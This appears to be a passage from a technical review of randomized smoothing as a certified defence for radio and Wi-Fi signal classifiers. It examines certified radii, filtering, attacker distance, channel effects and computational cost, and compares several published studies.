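The paper states a theorem for each order in which the defender can combine the filter with the noise. If the defender adds the noise first and filters each noisy copy, the radius is the one from Cohen and colleagues' formula. This follows directly, because their proof assumes nothing about the classifier, and the filter can count as part of it. If the defender filters the signal first and then adds the noise, the radius is

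*R* = *R*ₛ / *L*

where *R*ₛ is the radius of the smoothed classifier behind the filter, and *L* is the filter's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can stretch the difference between two signals. If *L* were 2, a perturbation of length 1 could reach the classifier with length 2, so the defender could guarantee only half the radius.

For a filter of this type, *L* is its largest gain at any frequency. A low-pass filter passes low frequencies at full strength, so *L* is 1 and the radius does not change. A filter that halved every frequency would nominally double the radius, but it would also halve the signal while the noise stayed the same, making the noisy copies harder to classify. Neither theorem gives a larger radius just because the filter removes high frequencies, since the guarantee must hold for every perturbation, including those the filter leaves unchanged. The filter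 can still enlarge the radius indirectly, by making the votes more unanimous.

The main evidence for the filter comes from tests under attack. With filtering and noise combined, average accuracy rose by 19.37 percentage points under FGSM, a one-step attack, and by 18.21 points under PGD. The paper does not say that either attack took the filter into account, and describes the perturbations only by their strength. If they were computed for a classifier without the filter, the gains were measured against an attacker who didn't know about the defense.

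The filter's effect on power gives some reason to suspect this. In the paper's measurements, filtering improved the signal-to-perturbation ratio by an average of only about 1.3 dB for ten of the eleven modulations. For the eleventh, AM-SSB, it removed about nine tenths of the signal's energy and worsened the ratio by nearly 7 dB. The small improvement for the other ten seems unlikely to explain a gain of 18 or 19 points. Retraining on filtered signals probably helped, but the filter also distorts a perturbation that was not designed to pass through it, much as the physical channel does.

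The certificates do not cover these attacks either. The paper chose σ = 0.001 as the best compromise between robustness and accuracy and used 10,000 copies, so no certified radius can exceed 0.0032. The weakest attack it mentions in these tests had a limit of 0.005, which allows about two and a half times the energy that the certificate could cover, and a limit of 0.02 allows nearly 40 times. It is also unclear how the filter affects certified accuracy, because the paper's conclusion says the filtered version outperforms plain smoothing, but its discussion of the certified results describes plain smoothing as consistently better than the other models.

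### 82.1% certified and 28.6% under attack

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes (revised 2026) applied smoothing to Wi-Fi sensing and compared it with adversarial training. The table gives their smoothing results, averaged across five networks.

| Task | No attack | Under attack | Certified | Mean radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity, first dataset | 93.7% | 28.6% | 82.1% | 0.59 |
| Activity, CSI-Bench | 77.8% | 22.5% | 39.1% | 0.49 |
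| Person identification, first dataset | 96.5% | 97.8% | 82.5% | 0.59 |
| Person identification, CSI-Bench | 99.6% | 99.8% | 86.1% | 0.59 |

Certified accuracy is a lower limit on accuracy under any attack within the certified radius. If the classifier's certified accuracy is 82.1%, no attack within that radius can reduce its accuracy to 28.6%. Assuming both figures describe the majority vote and not the network alone, they can both be correct only if the attacker used perturbations larger than the certified radius.

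The perturbations were large, with the attacker limited to a PSR of −10 dB, or about 32% of the recording's L2 norm. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes report a radius of 0.59 without relating it to the norm of the recordings. If they added the noise after normalising the data, as their description of the data suggests, a recording in the first dataset would have a norm of about 290. The attacker's limit would then be about 92, more than 150 times the radius. This estimate is uncertain because their smoothing formula replaces negative values with zero, which makes sense for raw signal strengths, which are never negative, but not for normalised ones.

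The paper also omits the number of noisy copies and the radius at which a recording counted as certified. The mean radius of 0.59 on the first activity dataset had a standard deviation of 0.00 across five very different networks. This would happen if the vote were unanimous for nearly every certified recording, because σ and the number of copies would then determine the radius and the network would hardly affect it.

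Gopalakrishnan and Hailes conclude that smoothing is the more secure of the two defenses overall, but their activity results only partly support this. Under attack, smoothing was more accurate than adversarial training on CSI-Bench (22.5% against 9.0%) but less accurate on the first dataset (28.6% against 36.3%), and the results varied widely between networks. Smoothing also provides a guarantee that adversarial training lacks, but only for perturbations much weaker than the ones they tested.

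### The attacker's distance and power

A certificate covers perturbations up to a certain length, measured at the receiver as *H*ₐ*δ*. The attacker chooses *δ* and where to send it from. With no obstacles, a radio wave's amplitude doubles when the distance halves, so an attacker who moves from 20 metres to 2 metres away delivers a perturbation ten times as long with the same transmitter.

Suppose a certificate covers perturbations up to a PSR of −28 dB, the most generous conversion of the 0.0032 radius, and the attacker has the same transmitter and antenna as the legitimate device. With no obstacles, the perturbation stays within the radius only if the attacker is at least 25 times as far from the receiver as the legitimate device is. For a device 10 metres away, that means at least 250 metres. If the radius corresponds to −50 dB, the distance for the same device is more than three kilometres.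 The operator of a fenced site might be able to keep attackers that far away, but would also have to know the maximum power of their transmitters.

The guarantee also applies only at the point where the defender adds the noise. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) makes this argument for sound, where adding noise to the waveform gives a different guarantee from adding it to features computed from the waveform. It recommends that studies state where the perturbation enters, how they scaled the signal, and how large the radius is relative to the signal. In radio, a certificate for spectrograms like those of Ma and colleagues would limit the change to the processed entries, not the transmitted power. None of the three radio studies expresses its certified radius relative to the strength of the signal.

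### Certified wrong answers

A certificate guarantees that the classifier's answer stays the same, but that answer may be wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, therefore describe the certified radius as the distance to the nearest input with a different label. Their example is a classifier that gives every input the same label with 75% of the votes. It would certify every input but would usually be wrong.

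The defender's vote also starts from the received signal, which may already include the attacker's perturbation. If the perturbation was smaller than the radius, the classifier would have given the same answer without it. If it was larger, the classifier may have certified the wrong answer that the attacker wanted. The defender cannot tell these cases apart from the radius, which does not measure what the attacker added.

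In spoofing, the attacker supplies the whole input, so a certificate guarantees only that small changes to the attacker's signal would not change the label. The classifier in the six-radio fingerprinting experiment gave nearly all of the intruder's repeated frames the same label, so it might well have certified many of them. An exact replay of a legitimate signal would get the same certificate as the original.

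Cullen and colleagues warn that certificates can help an attacker, because they reveal how far an input is from a change of label. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

### Changes in the channel and the receiver

Ordinary changes in a radio signal can be larger than a certified radius. If the channel rotates every sample by an angle *θ*, the signal moves by 2 sin(*θ*/2) times its norm. A one-degree rotation moves it by about 1.7% of its norm, or a PSR of −35 dB, and a ten-degree rotation corresponds to −15 dB. A classifier trained on signals with many different phases may handle both rotations, but a certificate at −35 dB covers only the one-degree rotation.

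Switching to a new receiver can also change the signal by more than the radius. In He and colleagues' simulation, the new receivers reduced accuracy considerably. They changed the signal by the equivalent of −21 and −18 dB, both larger than the most generous estimate for the 0.0032 radius.

Cullen and colleagues likewise argue that, for images, limits on a perturbation's length are unlikely to cover rotations or shifts. Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise would give guarantees for other sets of perturbations, which might one day include channel effects. The three radio studies use only added Gaussian noise, so their guarantees do not cover fading, delay or phase rotation.

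### What the guarantee costs

Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one photograph using 100,000 noisy copies on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti, a graphics processor from 2018. Radio classifiers are much smaller and today's processors are faster, but signals arrive continuously. At 20 million samples per second, a receiver records about 156,000 windows of 128 samples each second. Certifying all of them with 10,000 copies each would take about 1.6 billion classifications per second. A spectrum monitor could certify only selected windows, or classify by a vote over fewer copies without a certified radius.

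The noise also lowers accuracy. On photographs, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, with 67% accuracy on unperturbed images. To certify a radius of 3.0, they needed four times the noise, and certified accuracy fell to 12% and accuracy on unperturbed images to 44%.

An attacker can also make the classifier abstain. A perturbation slightly shorter than the certified radius can't change the winning class, but it can make the vote so close that the classifier often gives no answer. That may be enough for an attacker who only wants to stop a regulator from identifying a transmission. Cohen and colleagues note that a defender could certify a smaller radius within which the winning class also keeps a clear lead.

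Each certificate also has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong at the usual confidence level. A receiver that certified a million signals could therefore issue up to about 1,000 invalid certificates on average, even without an attacker.

Even when the certified radius is small, a slightly larger perturbation may fail. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022), in *Randomized Smoothing Under Attack*, attacked smoothed image classifiers with black-box methods that used only the final labels. The perturbations that succeeded were at least 30 times as long as the certified radius. An attacker with full knowledge of the classifier would probably have needed smaller perturbations, so the true gap may be smaller. They also found that votes with fewer noisy copies were harder to attack, although fewer copies mean a smaller certified radius. With few copies, the answer near a boundary varies from one query to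 the next, which makes the boundary harder to find by trial and error. This benefit probably matters less in radio, where attackers can rarely query the classifier.
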